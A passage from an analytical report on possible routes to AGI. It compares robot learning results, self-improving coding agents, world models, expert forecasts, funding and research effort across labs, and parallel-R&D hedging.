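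The robot can also complete about 90% of the tasks by recovering from mistakes. If it still slips once in 100 steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten slips, only one step in 1,000 ends in failure. This is one reason developers put so much effort into teaching robots to correct themselves.

*GaP* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a real robot arm that plugged USB-C cables into a row of seven sockets. In ascending order, 32 of 35 insertions succeeded (91%). If failures were independent, the arm should have filled all seven sockets in about 53% of runs, and it did so in two of five. In descending order, 32 of 35 insertions succeeded again, but the arm completed four of five runs because all three failures happened in the same run. Real errors often cluster like this, so a calculation that assumes independent failures can be too pessimistic.

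### Results in unfamiliar homes

Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in August 2026 that weak generalization was the biggest bottleneck in embodied AI, according to 文汇报's *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI“下一个必争之地”会诞生人类智能吗？* (2026). Standard benchmarks can hide the problem. Kadam and Parsa report that two well-known models, OpenVLA and π0, scored above 90% on a popular set of simulated tasks. When researchers moved the objects slightly from their training positions, both models' scores fell to 0%. In a separate test, many models largely ignored the instruction, which suggests that they had memorized movements for a familiar scene.

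Figure's test of Helix 2.5 in September 2026 was much more demanding. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where its humanoid robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean account of the test, reports results for Helix 2.5 and for an otherwise identical model that had not first learned from Index.

| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
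|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying | all 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Towels | all four folded and in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Bed | both pillows and the duvet in place | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Total | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure gave no partial credit and counted a trial as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. It collected no training data in the test homes and kept the toys, towels and bedding used in the tests out of the training data. But it trained a separate version of the model for each chore, using data from other places. The robots transferred a chore they had practiced to a new home, but they were not tested on working out a new chore.

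The comparison is strong evidence that human physical experience can help a robot, since both models had the same design and the same data on each chore. It also weakens the idea that a machine must gain its physical knowledge through its own body, because Helix 2.5 learned first from people's activity and then from a smaller amount of data on each chore.

Rival developers were less impressed. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that Tony Zhao, the head of Sunday, pointed to the 183 failures and argued that useful work requires reliability as well as generalization. Nikolai Ensslen, who founded a robot-control company, said the results proved that imitation learning doesn't generalize at all. Ensslen's conclusion goes too far, because a jump from 8% to 56% in unfamiliar homes is generalization, even if it is far from good enough for a product.

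Zhao's objection is harder to answer. Sunday's own model folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. Each attempt involved one garment, while Figure's robot had to fold four towels, so its 62% success rate implies about 89% per towel if each fold was independent. Sunday's result shows that high reliability is possible on a single chore, but the comparison doesn't show which model is better because the companies' robots, objects and rules also differed.

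Figure expects more data to close the gap. 极客公园 reports that the company trained models on four amounts of Index data, each twice the last, while keeping the model's size and the data on each chore fixed. Every doubling reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movement. Using only the three smaller runs, Figure predicted the error of the largest one to within 0.54% of the whole range. This is promising, but three doublings are a short trend, and a smaller prediction error may not mean fewer failed chores. The company has nonetheless committed $3.5 billion to computing power.

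### LeCun's challenge

In July 2026, LeCun answered claims that AI was close to human level by pointing to self-driving cars, the chores a ten-year-old can do, and house cats. He has argued for years that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, that a child can clear a dinner table the first time someone asks, and that no machine understands the physical world as well as a cat.

Driving shows that a machine can acquire a skill without learning it as efficiently as a person. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but their developers needed years of work and vast amounts of driving data. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) points out that people bought cars long before cars could drive themselves, and millions of drivers produced data as they drove. A household robot that can't do anything useful, by contrast, has no buyers, so it collects no data. Dream Labs hopes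 to solve this problem with a model that, according to the company, can operate two-armed robots it has never controlled before. The company also notes that a capable pair of arms can now cost as little as $2,000.

The results from Helix 2.5 and Sunday's robot don't come close to the range of things a ten-year-old can do around the house. A child who has never folded a towel can follow a spoken explanation and then use the same understanding to set a table. Helix 2.5 needed separate training for each of its three chores and still failed at nearly half of its attempts. Sunday's robot is far more reliable, but that result is for folding clothes.

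A cat can jump onto a crowded shelf without knocking anything over, and no current robot controls its body as well overall. But AI systems without bodies can write software and prove theorems, which cats can't do. This supports LeCun's view that today's AI lacks something important about the physical world, but it is also evidence against the idea that abstract reasoning has to be built on understanding the physical world. His comparisons therefore give good reason to expect Physical AGI to come after cognitive AGI, but much weaker reason to expect cognitive AGI to take a long time.

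### Agents that engineer robots

Backers of the self-improvement route reply that robotics advances slowly partly because the engineering is slow. Engineers have to combine cameras, grasping, motion planning and error recovery into a working system, and usually redo much of this work for each new job. Coding agents can take over some of it.

Chen and colleagues built a system called Graph-as-Policy, or GaP, in which agents write a robot's control program. The agents start with a description of the job and a library of 51 ready-made skills, such as recognizing an object or planning a grasp. They connect the skills into a flowchart, run it in simulation on many variations of the job, find where it fails and change that part. Once the program works, the robot can run it without the agents.

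In one test, a robot had to turn on a stove, put a pan of popcorn on it and turn the stove off. The agents' initial program succeeded in 33% of simulated attempts. The agents found that the gripper kept missing the pan, so they set the vision system to look for the handle and adjusted where the robot put the pan down. After ten rounds, which took at most two and a half hours, the program succeeded in 94% of simulated attempts and 18 of 20 real ones.

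The agents' programs also worked well when objects were moved from their usual places. In a simulated grocery task with several kinds of variation, GaP succeeded 97% of the time and π0.5 20%, although π0.5 had scored 96% when the objects stayed near their usual places. GaP had an advantage because it received the exact shape of every object and the range of possible positions. It is reasonable to expect that information in a factory, but not in an unfamiliar kitchen.

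On a simulated crate-washing job, GaP came close to matching a program that an expert had written by hand, failing 7 of 150 trials against the expert program's 2. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that GaP isn't reliable enough for industry yet. It is also too slow. Industry expects about 500 items an hour, and GaP's improved grocery program reached 124 in simulation.

Other researchers have the agent control the robot while it works. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) does this on a physical robot without first refining a program in simulation. This takes less preparation, but a finished program can run thousands of times without further spending on the coding model.

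By October 2026, agents had begun building the simulators too. In *I changed my mind about world models*, Lorica (2026) describes an experiment by Goldberg's group at Berkeley. The researchers gave a frontier model ordinary physics software and a brief clip of a robot cleaning ink from a metal bar with a sponge. The model built a simulation of the scene, and agents used it to improve the robot's program before trying the program on the real robot. In one trial, the robot knocked the bar over because the video had not shown how heavy the bar was.

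Lorica concludes that companies building learned world models now have to show what they add for well-defined industrial jobs, since a language model and conventional physics software can already do so much. The failed trial suggests one possible answer, which is that a learned model might estimate weight, friction or stiffness better than an agent can from a few seconds of video.

Lorica also reports a test by Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, on robots already working in customers' warehouses. Agents analyzed 500 events from production and developed three possible improvements in about ten hours. The company then tried all three on working robots for ten days. Two made the robots slower, but the third raised output by 4.2 packages an hour, and Ambi installed it on 30% of its American fleet.

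In the Ambi test, agents produced three serious engineering proposals in ten hours, which is very fast, but the physical test took 24 times as long. Even if the agents had worked instantly, the whole cycle would have fallen only from about 250 hours to 240. Without the physical test, the company might have installed a change that made things worse.

Developers can shorten testing by using more robots, since 100 of them could finish a 600-hour reliability test in six hours. They can also rely more on simulation, as long as it predicts what happens on real hardware. Coding agents can help improve the simulators, but they need measurements from real robots to find where a simulation is wrong.

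## How do the routes combine into a forecast of when AGI arrives?

Physical testing slows robotics, but it delays AGI only if AGI needs robots. A forecast therefore depends on both how long each route would take by itself and how the routes relate. AGI arrives when the first route succeeds if any one is enough, or when the last succeeds if all three are needed. Many backers of coding agents instead expect self-improvement to succeed first and then produce whatever the other two routes would have supplied, in which case AGI would arrive some time after self-improvement succeeds.

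### The earliest and the latest of three dates

Suppose, for illustration, that self-improvement would take 5 years on average, world models 10 and robotics 15. Suppose also that the three waits are independent and exponential, so a route that hasn't yet succeeded always has the same chance of succeeding in the next year.

A route with a mean wait of 5 years succeeds at a rate of 1/5 per year. If any success will do, the rates add up, so the mean wait for the earliest is

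1 / (1/5 + 1/10 + 1/15) ≈ 2.7 years.

This is shorter than the 5 years for self-improvement alone because one of the slower routes sometimes gets there first. To find the mean wait for the latest, add the three means, subtract the mean earliest date for each pair, and add back the mean earliest date for all three:

5 + 10 + 15 − 3.33 − 3.75 − 6 + 2.73 ≈ 19.6 years.

The chance of AGI within five years is 84% if any one route is enough and 7% if AGI needs all three. Two people could therefore agree about each route's chances and still disagree this much about AGI. Someone who considers the two cases equally likely should average the probabilities, which gives about 46%.

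In the arrangement with a lag, on average 14.6 of the 19.6 years come after self-improvement has succeeded. If automated research did the remaining work ten times faster, that work would take about 1.5 years and the whole wait would average 6.5 years.

It is unrealistic to treat the routes as independent, because they share chips, investors and pretrained models. A chip shortage or a financial crash would delay all of them. When the routes speed up and slow down together, the earliest and latest dates move closer together. In the extreme case, a single factor determines all three waits, so robotics always takes three times as long as self-improvement. On average, the earliest date is then 5 years away and the latest is 15. Competition for researchers has the opposite effect, since a person who joins one route often leaves another.

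### What seven forecasters expect

The forecasts below are hard to compare because people are predicting different things. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Hassabis gave their January forecasts in a conversation at Davos, which the World Economic Forum transcribed. LeCun spoke separately there, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. Hassabis's October forecast comes from 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. The November forecasts come from Patel's essay, Patel's discussion with Kokotajlo and Erdil, and an interview with Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

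| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What would arrive | When | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | January 2026 | AI better than people at everything | one to two years, maybe a little longer | speed |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 50% by the end of the decade | missing ingredients and definition |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI, still strictly defined | two to three years | definition |
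| LeCun | January 2026 | human-level AI | no date, and never from language models alone | missing ingredients |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030, plausibly in 2027 | speed |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI more competent than any expert, after an intelligence explosion | over 50% before 2029 | speed |
| Erdil | November 2026 | the same | about 20% before 2029 | speed |
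| Erdil | November 2026 | full automation | median of 2040 | speed |
| Christiano | November 2026 | superintelligence | about one third within a year, if development does not slow | speed |

Patel, Kokotajlo, Christiano and Amodei all expect self-improvement to come first and the rest to follow after a short lag. Patel thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and that automated research will then compress a great deal of progress into one year. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that labs will fully automate AI research in 2027.

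Christiano's figure is conditional, and he wants developers to slow down so that the condition isn't met. If the chance stayed at one third every year, superintelligence would have a 50% chance of arriving within about 1.7 years. Christiano did not make that extrapolation, but it shows how far his estimate is from Erdil's, which is equivalent to roughly 10% a year until 2029.

By the end of 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about the odds of a software intelligence explosion.

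Someone who gives some weight to a very fast feedback loop, and more to one that fades, can reasonably hold both a 20% chance before 2029 and a median of 2040. If an explosion would quickly bring full automation, the two figures imply a yearly chance of about 10% until 2029 and about 4% after that. Quoting only the 2040 median would leave out the 20% chance of something much sooner.

### Amodei, Hassabis and LeCun

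At Davos, Amodei based his forecast on models that are good at coding and AI research and that help build the next generation of models. He thought AI might be six to 12 months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish. He said AI can't speed up some parts of the loop, such as chip manufacturing and training time. But he found it very hard to see how the process could take longer than a few years.

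Amodei's 12 months end in January 2027. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, but in August it did none of the company's measured model-development work fully autonomously. So his forecast was more accurate about writing code than about doing the whole job.

Hassabis agreed that coding and mathematics are easier to automate because a computer can check the result. A prediction in chemistry or physics may need an experiment, which takes longer. He also thought current systems couldn't come up with an important question or theory, and that "one or two missing ingredients" might remain. Kahn reports that Hassabis named several missing abilities, including learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning.

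Amodei said his disagreement with Hassabis ultimately comes down to how fast the coding loop closes, but Hassabis also has a broader definition of AGI. Hassabis said on stage that AGI includes working robots, and that having hardware in the loop may limit how fast a system can improve itself.

By October 2026, Hassabis had shortened his forecast to two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. 程 reports that earlier that year he had already moved to three to five years. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*, describes the AGI in Hassabis's latest forecast as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and Hassabis still proposes a very hard test for it. He therefore seems to have changed his mind about how quickly researchers can fill the gaps, rather than lowered his standard for AGI. It is less clear whether the October forecast includes robots.

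LeCun gave no date for AGI at Davos. He thinks its arrival depends on the world-model route, however fast coding agents improve. At Brown, he described modest hopes for the next five years, which suggest that he doesn't expect human-level AI until sometime in the 2030s or later.

### How the definition changes the date

According to Kahn, Hassabis said in January that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, whereas OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that we are already beginning to slip past it. Much of the difference comes from how they define AGI. Hassabis means a system with every human cognitive ability, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists.

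In Hassabis's Einstein test, as 程 describes it, researchers would give an AI only the scientific knowledge that existed before 1901, then see whether it could work out, without hints, what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity, the explanation of the photoelectric effect, the theory of Brownian motion and E = mc². Hassabis thinks that high scores on fixed benchmarks show only that developers have optimized a system for narrow tasks.

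Almost no human would pass the test. Passing also depends on more than creativity, because far less text survives from before 1901 than a modern language model needs for training. A system that could produce original theories if trained on more text might still fail because it learns inefficiently from so little.

Hassabis's colleagues at Google DeepMind use a much easier standard. Their report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as a system roughly as intelligent as one person, with median human performance on most cognitive tasks. A system could easily meet that definition and still fail the Einstein test.

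They require artificial superintelligence (ASI) to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. An AI that only matched human experts across a broad set of tasks would fall between their definitions of AGI and ASI. Patel's forecast of AI at least as good as the best experts by 2030 could therefore come true without ASI in their sense.

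Their estimate of growth in effective compute gives a rough idea of how much later AGI would arrive under a stricter definition. They multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for hardware performance per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. At that rate, a definition that required 100 times as much effective compute as another would be met two years later.

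| Assumption about growth | Yearly growth in effective compute | Delay from a hundredfold higher requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues' rounded estimate | 10 times | 2 years |
| Algorithms improve sixfold a year instead of threefold | 22.5 times | 1.5 years |
| Investment stays flat | 4.5 times | 3.1 years |

An intelligence explosion could shrink the delay between meeting the two cognitive definitions to months, so the choice between them matters more to someone who expects slow progress. Requiring robots, by contrast, adds another route that has to succeed, and something other than computing power may be holding that route back.

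### Google DeepMind's four pathways

Genewein and colleagues start from a world that already has AGI and ask how it could lead to ASI, so they don't forecast when AGI will arrive. But their scheme is useful here because several of the same mechanisms could operate before AGI. They describe four pathways:

- Scaling means continuing with more computing power, larger models and more data.
- A paradigm shift replaces or extends current methods. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) puts new architectures and world models in this group.
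- Recursive improvement uses AI to improve AI research, and so to produce better AI.
- In a collective, superintelligence emerges from a very large number of agents working together. Developers can copy an agent along with everything in its memory, so a thousand copies can start with experience that only one of them had to gather.

Coding agents belong mainly to the recursive improvement pathway, and LeCun's program mainly to the paradigm shift pathway. Robotics has no pathway of its own, and Genewein and colleagues leave forecasts of general robotics out of their report. They treat physical work as an obstacle instead. *Google DeepMind Maps the Path From AGI to Superintelligence* (2026), a summary of the report, lists the speed of real-world experiments as one of the constraints, under the name "Embodied Bottleneck".

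The routes can run in parallel and help each other. More chips would let a lab run a larger collective of agents, which might find a new architecture that uses the chips better. AGI would then arrive sooner than a model that treats the routes as independent implies. A shared obstacle, such as a shortage of good data, could slow several routes at once and make AGI arrive later than that model implies.

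Genewein and colleagues give no date for ASI. They think progress might continue without major obstacles until at least 2030, but that current methods may also reach their limits by then. They warn that when growth is exponential or faster, small errors in the estimated growth rate compound so quickly that a mean or median date may not help much with decisions.

### Does needing robots or world models put AGI far off?

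If automated research could produce a good world model in six months, AGI could need one and still arrive soon. The common argument that AGI is far away because it needs world models or robots therefore depends on the premise that researchers can't supply them quickly.

In the illustrative numbers, self-improvement takes 5 years on average, and the other routes then need another 14.6 years. If automated research speeds up only the part of this remaining work that doesn't have to wait for hardware experiments or physical data collection, the forecast depends heavily on how much of the work is physical.

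| Share of remaining work that AI can't speed up | Mean total wait if the rest goes ten times faster | Mean total wait if the rest is instant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 years | 5.0 years |
| A quarter | 9.8 years | 8.7 years |
| Half | 13.1 years | 12.3 years |
| All | 19.6 years | 19.6 years |

If half of the work has to happen at physical speed, even infinitely fast researchers would finish less than a year sooner than researchers who are ten times faster. More robots working in parallel or a learning method that needs less data could shorten the physical part.

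For world models, the share of physical work is probably small, because researchers can measure much of their progress on recorded video. Robotics is closer to the bottom of the table. In the Ambi Robotics test, trials on working robots took up nearly all the time.

The history of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, gives some support to both sides. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) introduces, Hassabis recalled that most people had thought the problem was at least 10 to 20 years from having enough data and the right algorithms. Researchers had determined only about 150,000 structures, out of some 200 million known proteins. DeepMind succeeded with those, which shows that a better method can make up for a seemingly hopeless shortage of data. But laboratories had taken about 50 years to collect those structures. Robotics has no comparable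 archive yet, although companies are now building large ones.

Tasks that don't involve physical hardware can also have slow feedback. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, considers the gap between clean, well-defined tasks and messy real-world ones one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Experimenters have tried to measure this gap by letting AI managers run a real café and shop, where they deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. An agent may have to wait months to learn whether its hiring decisions were good, even though the job is entirely cognitive.

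Agents might also need a world model before they can automate research. Hassabis said at Davos that closing the self-improvement loop in some domains "may need AGI itself". Suppose agents do need a world model first, and people must develop it at the ordinary pace. With the same illustrative numbers, the world model takes 10 years on average and self-improvement another 5, so AI research becomes automated after 15 years instead of 5. If this order were right, LeCun's view would imply a long wait. But coding agents can already write simple world models themselves, which makes this order less likely for software.

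If AGI needs world models, that is therefore only a weak reason to expect it later, unless coding agents need those models before they can do research. A need for robots is a stronger reason, because much of robotics work happens in real time, but the length of the delay depends on how much physical data robots need.

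## How is research effort divided among the routes today?

How long world models or robots delay AGI depends partly on how much effort goes into them now. No public account breaks down AI research by route, but money, computing power and published papers are each partial measures of it.

### Which developers pursue which routes

| Developer | Main routes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | all three | Gemini language models; Genie 4 and Dreamer 4; the robot model RT-2 |
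| Nvidia | world models and robotics | Cosmos; GR00T N1 |
| Meta | language models and world models | V-JEPA 2, which also controlled robot arms |
| OpenAI | mainly self-improvement | the goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 |
| Anthropic | self-improvement | Claude's share of model-development work |
| Recursive Superintelligence; Sakana AI's dedicated lab | self-improvement | agents that rewrite their own code (Sakana AI) |
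| AMI Labs; World Labs; Overworld | world models | compressed predictors; 3D scenes; game worlds |
| Figure; Physical Intelligence; Sunday | robotics | household robots |

The table shows where a developer has a program, but not how large the program is. The big companies don't publish their research staff by route, so a robotics team of five would look the same here as a team of five hundred. Google DeepMind's robotics work may be substantial, since *State of Robotics 2026* (2026), a survey by the venture capital firm F-Prime, lists DeepMind and Hyundai as the customers for this year's deployments of the humanoid robot Atlas.

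Nvidia also backs other companies' research. It has invested in AMI Labs and the robot maker NEURA Robotics, and it sells chips to developers on every route.

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, set up a lab specifically for recursive self-improvement. One of the company's earlier systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine, kept a growing collection of coding agents that rewrote their own code, which more than doubled the system's score on SWE-bench, a software engineering test. Sakana AI wants to make self-improvement work on a modest computing budget, so counting chips would greatly understate its effort. Its plan starts with building "world simulators", so even this specialist lab doesn't fit neatly into one route.

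### Computing power and money at the language-model labs

Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026) that about a third of the AI computing power coming online in 2026 is for Anthropic and OpenAI. Their share at the end of 2025 was smaller. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI then used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power, and the five developers with the most together probably used less than half.

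Both estimates include the chips that serve customers. Epoch AI separated Anthropic's 2025 spending on research from its spending on serving customers, using figures from the news site The Information. Revenue of $4.5 billion and a projected loss of $5.2 billion add up to total spending of $9.7 billion. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion of that on training models, which Epoch AI treats as research computing. At a gross margin of 40%, serving customers would have cost 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion.

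Research therefore took about 60% of Anthropic's computing budget. If Anthropic still divided its chips this way and OpenAI did the same, their research would use about a fifth of the new computing power in 2026. That is a large assumption, because Anthropic's revenue has grown greatly since then and OpenAI may divide its chips differently.

Research computing includes experiments and the final training of new models. Epoch AI compared the computing used for each at three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, but found too little evidence to generalize about how companies split it between the two.

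The amount of computing used for research also doesn't show how much effort goes into automating research, but the companies' stated plans give some indication. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's October stock-market prospectus as making recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", its core business plan. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. The prospectus also describes a product that would need similar abilities. In *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, Franzen (2026) summarizes this product as millions of autonomous collaborators that work on assignments for weeks.

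Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, while *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) refers in its headline to a "$441 billion asterisk" on the business. Either amount is more than 100 times the $3.5 billion that Figure has committed to computing for its robots. But the contracts may cover different periods, and much of Anthropic's computing power will serve customers rather than research.

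Fundraising is similarly imbalanced. *Market snapshot · April 2026* (2026), which draws on Crunchbase data, reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic $30 billion and xAI $20 billion. Together they took 58% of venture capital invested worldwide that quarter.

But money raised is a poor measure of research. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand. Reported losses are a poor measure too. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, but Mowshowitz explains that nearly all of it came from an accounting change in the value of notes as the company's stock rose, not from spending on research or anything else.

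### Money for world models and robots

AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it was less than three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Investors valued the company at $3.5 billion before the investment. LeCun founded AMI Labs to build world models, so its funding is one of the few large sums that clearly belong to a single route.

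Other world-model spending is harder to count. World Labs is joining AMD, so future spending on its work may fall under AMD's research budget rather than appear as a funding round. Some companies also have aims other than AGI. Overworld, for example, builds video game worlds that respond to the player. ABC News reports that its founder, Louis Castricato, left a doctoral program after nearly eight years of studying language models because he thought only applications were left to work on.

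Robotics has more published figures, but they cover very different kinds of robots. For 2025, PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* counts $27.6 billion of venture investment in 1,009 deals. F-Prime also uses PitchBook's data, but counts $20.4 billion because it covers only the Americas, Europe and Israel and defines the industry differently.

General-purpose robots get less than half of this money. F-Prime puts funding for humanoids and general robot models at $6.1 billion in 2025, up from $2.0 billion in 2024 and $0.3 billion in 2023. The rest went to machines such as military drones, surgical robots, warehouse machines and driverless vehicles. Work on these can yield useful engineering knowledge, but few of their developers are trying to build AGI.

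The same caution applies to the much larger totals for 2026. *Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion* (Faisal, 2026) reports F-Prime's newer figures of $50.7 billion by the end of September and a projected $60.7 billion for the year. Driverless vehicles and defense account for much of this funding, and the driverless-taxi company Waymo alone raised $16 billion. Crunchbase's count is lower but also shows rapid growth, with robotics startups raising $9.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $4.3 billion a year earlier, according to Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics*.

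Among companies working on general-purpose robots, Faisal lists rounds of $1.4 billion each for NEURA Robotics and Skild AI, $1 billion for Physical Intelligence and $700 million for FieldAI. Sunday, Humanoid and Maven Robotics raised another $417 million between them. The seven rounds total about $4.9 billion. NEURA may receive less than its full amount, since TechInsights' *NEURA Robotics Raises $1.4B to Advance Physical AI Platform* (2026) describes the round as "up to" $1.4 billion. But the list also leaves out smaller rounds and most Chinese companies.

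### What researchers publish

The number of published papers is the best available proxy for the number of people working on each route. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) extracted keywords from 80,814 papers that five leading AI conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025. Of the 19,800 papers from 2025, 3,720 had a keyword containing "language model" and 40 had one containing "world model", a ratio of 93 to 1.

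That ratio greatly exaggerates the gap between the routes. Most papers on language models have nothing to do with automating AI research, while a paper on predicting video may contribute to world models without using the term. A closer comparison is between AI agents and world models. Agents had more than 150 papers in 2025, and world models had almost as many, up to 124, if the 84 papers on video generation are added to the 40 on world models. This comparison is also imperfect, since most work on agents isn't about AI research and much video generation is for entertainment.

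Neither count covers robotics, which has its own conferences. Paper counts also leave out research that companies keep secret and labor that isn't research, such as the work of the 90,000 people who record everyday activities for Figure each week.

The number of papers on world models rose from 4 in 2023 to 10 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban include world models among the topics that may soon surge, based on how early and how widely the term has spread. When they applied the same criteria to data from 2022, only 27% of the topics they flagged tripled within three years, which was twice the rate for all topics. The criteria therefore have some predictive value, but a forecast about any one topic is more likely to be wrong than right.

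### Has AI research become narrower?

The worry that AI researchers are crowding into one approach predates ChatGPT. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022) studied 1.84 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv up to August 2020. They picked out the AI papers, used an algorithm to find topics in the abstracts, and measured diversity in three ways.

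The balance measure depends on how evenly papers are spread across topics. The Rao–Stirling index also reflects how different the topics are. For each pair of topics, it multiplies their two shares by the distance between them. An equal split between two topics at a distance of 1 contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, while a split of 90% to 10% at the same distance contributes 0.09. An equal split between two similar topics, at a distance of 0.2, contributes 0.05. The third measure, Weitzman's, uses only the distances, so a neglected topic counts as much as a popular one.

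On the first two measures, diversity rose sharply after 2012 and stopped rising around 2017. Weitzman's measure rose earlier and then mostly leveled off. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with other methods and found a decline in some cases. They therefore have strong evidence that diversity stagnated up to 2020, but weaker evidence that it fell.

They also compared papers involving companies with all the others. A larger collection of papers usually covers more topics, so they took random samples of 1,000 papers from each group. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on subjects such as online advertising, recommendation systems and computing hardware, while universities did relatively more work on health and the ethics of AI.

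The difference was less clear across 188 individual organizations, after adjusting for the number of papers each published. Companies were less diverse in 15 of 18 versions of the analysis, but the difference was clearly distinguishable from chance in only five. Google, Microsoft and leading universities, including MIT and Stanford, were among the narrowest organizations. Competition for the same products may narrow companies' research, but it can't be the whole explanation if elite universities are just as narrow.

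Newer studies suggest that the field has narrowed since 2020. Khanbayov and Kurban find that work is concentrating on fewer themes, most clearly at ACL, the main conference on language processing, where the five largest topics account for a growing share of papers. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that computer science papers have become more similar in topic, which it attributes to the field's shift toward deep learning and generative AI. Physics and mathematics have hardly changed. Both studies used different measures from Klinger and colleagues, and Khanbayov and Kurban did not compare companies with universities.

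Automated research could narrow the field further. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared agents' research ideas with human papers in the same areas and found that the agents' ideas covered a 7.5% narrower range. Ideas from different language models also often overlapped, so using several models may not add much variety.

### A rough ratio

Yearly spending is the fairest way to compare the routes, but estimating it requires several assumptions. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Its costs were therefore about $15 billion, or $60 billion a year. If research computing still made up 42% of total costs, as in 2025, Anthropic would be spending $25 billion a year on it. If that share had halved as the company served more customers, the figure would be about $12.5 billion.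 If OpenAI spends the same amount, the two companies together spend $25 billion to $50 billion a year on research computing.

AMI Labs' funding round and the seven robotics rounds total about $5.9 billion. If the companies spend this over two years, that is about $3 billion a year. Adding smaller rounds, Chinese companies and the teams inside Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Meta might triple the annual figure to $9 billion, although the size of those teams is a guess.

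| What counts as self-improvement | Yearly spending | Ratio to world models and robotics combined |
|---|---|---|
| all research computing at OpenAI and Anthropic | $25–50 billion | about 3 to 1 up to 17 to 1 |
| 26% of that computing | $6.5–13 billion | about 0.7 to 1 up to 4 to 1 |

The first row leaves out language-model research at Google, Meta and xAI, so the true ratio could be higher. In the rounds counted here, robotics received almost five times as much as AMI Labs, which represents the world-model route. The real gap between those two routes is probably smaller, because much of the work on world models happens inside large companies and some robot developers also build world models.

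The second row uses the share of Anthropic's model-development work that Claude led in August. The share is of tasks, not computing power, so it is only a proxy for how much of the research is already automated. By this stricter count, self-improvement may receive no more money than world models and robotics combined.

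## When is pursuing several routes at once a sound hedge?

Coding agents may get many times as much money as world models and robotics. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because most of the money should go to coding agents if they are much more likely to lead to AGI. A hedge is an investment made because it pays off when the main bet fails. Whether a hedge is worth making depends on how much diverting money from the main bet would set that bet back.

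In the simplest case, a single decision-maker, such as the head of a lab, has a fixed budget and takes everyone else's plans as given.

### Nelson's parallel prototypes

Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, studied this problem in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959). He modeled the idea that the most efficient way to develop something new may be to run several projects side by side while they are still cheap, then continue only with the best. He thought this made most sense when the advance was large, nobody knew which design was best, and a prototype cost little compared with the finished system.

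*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells a worked example from a 1961 article by Nelson. The Air Force wants a new fighter plane. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months and reveals whether the design is good. The design has a 40% chance of being good, in which case it needs another $50 million and 20 months. A poor design also works in the end, but needs another $100 million and 50 months.

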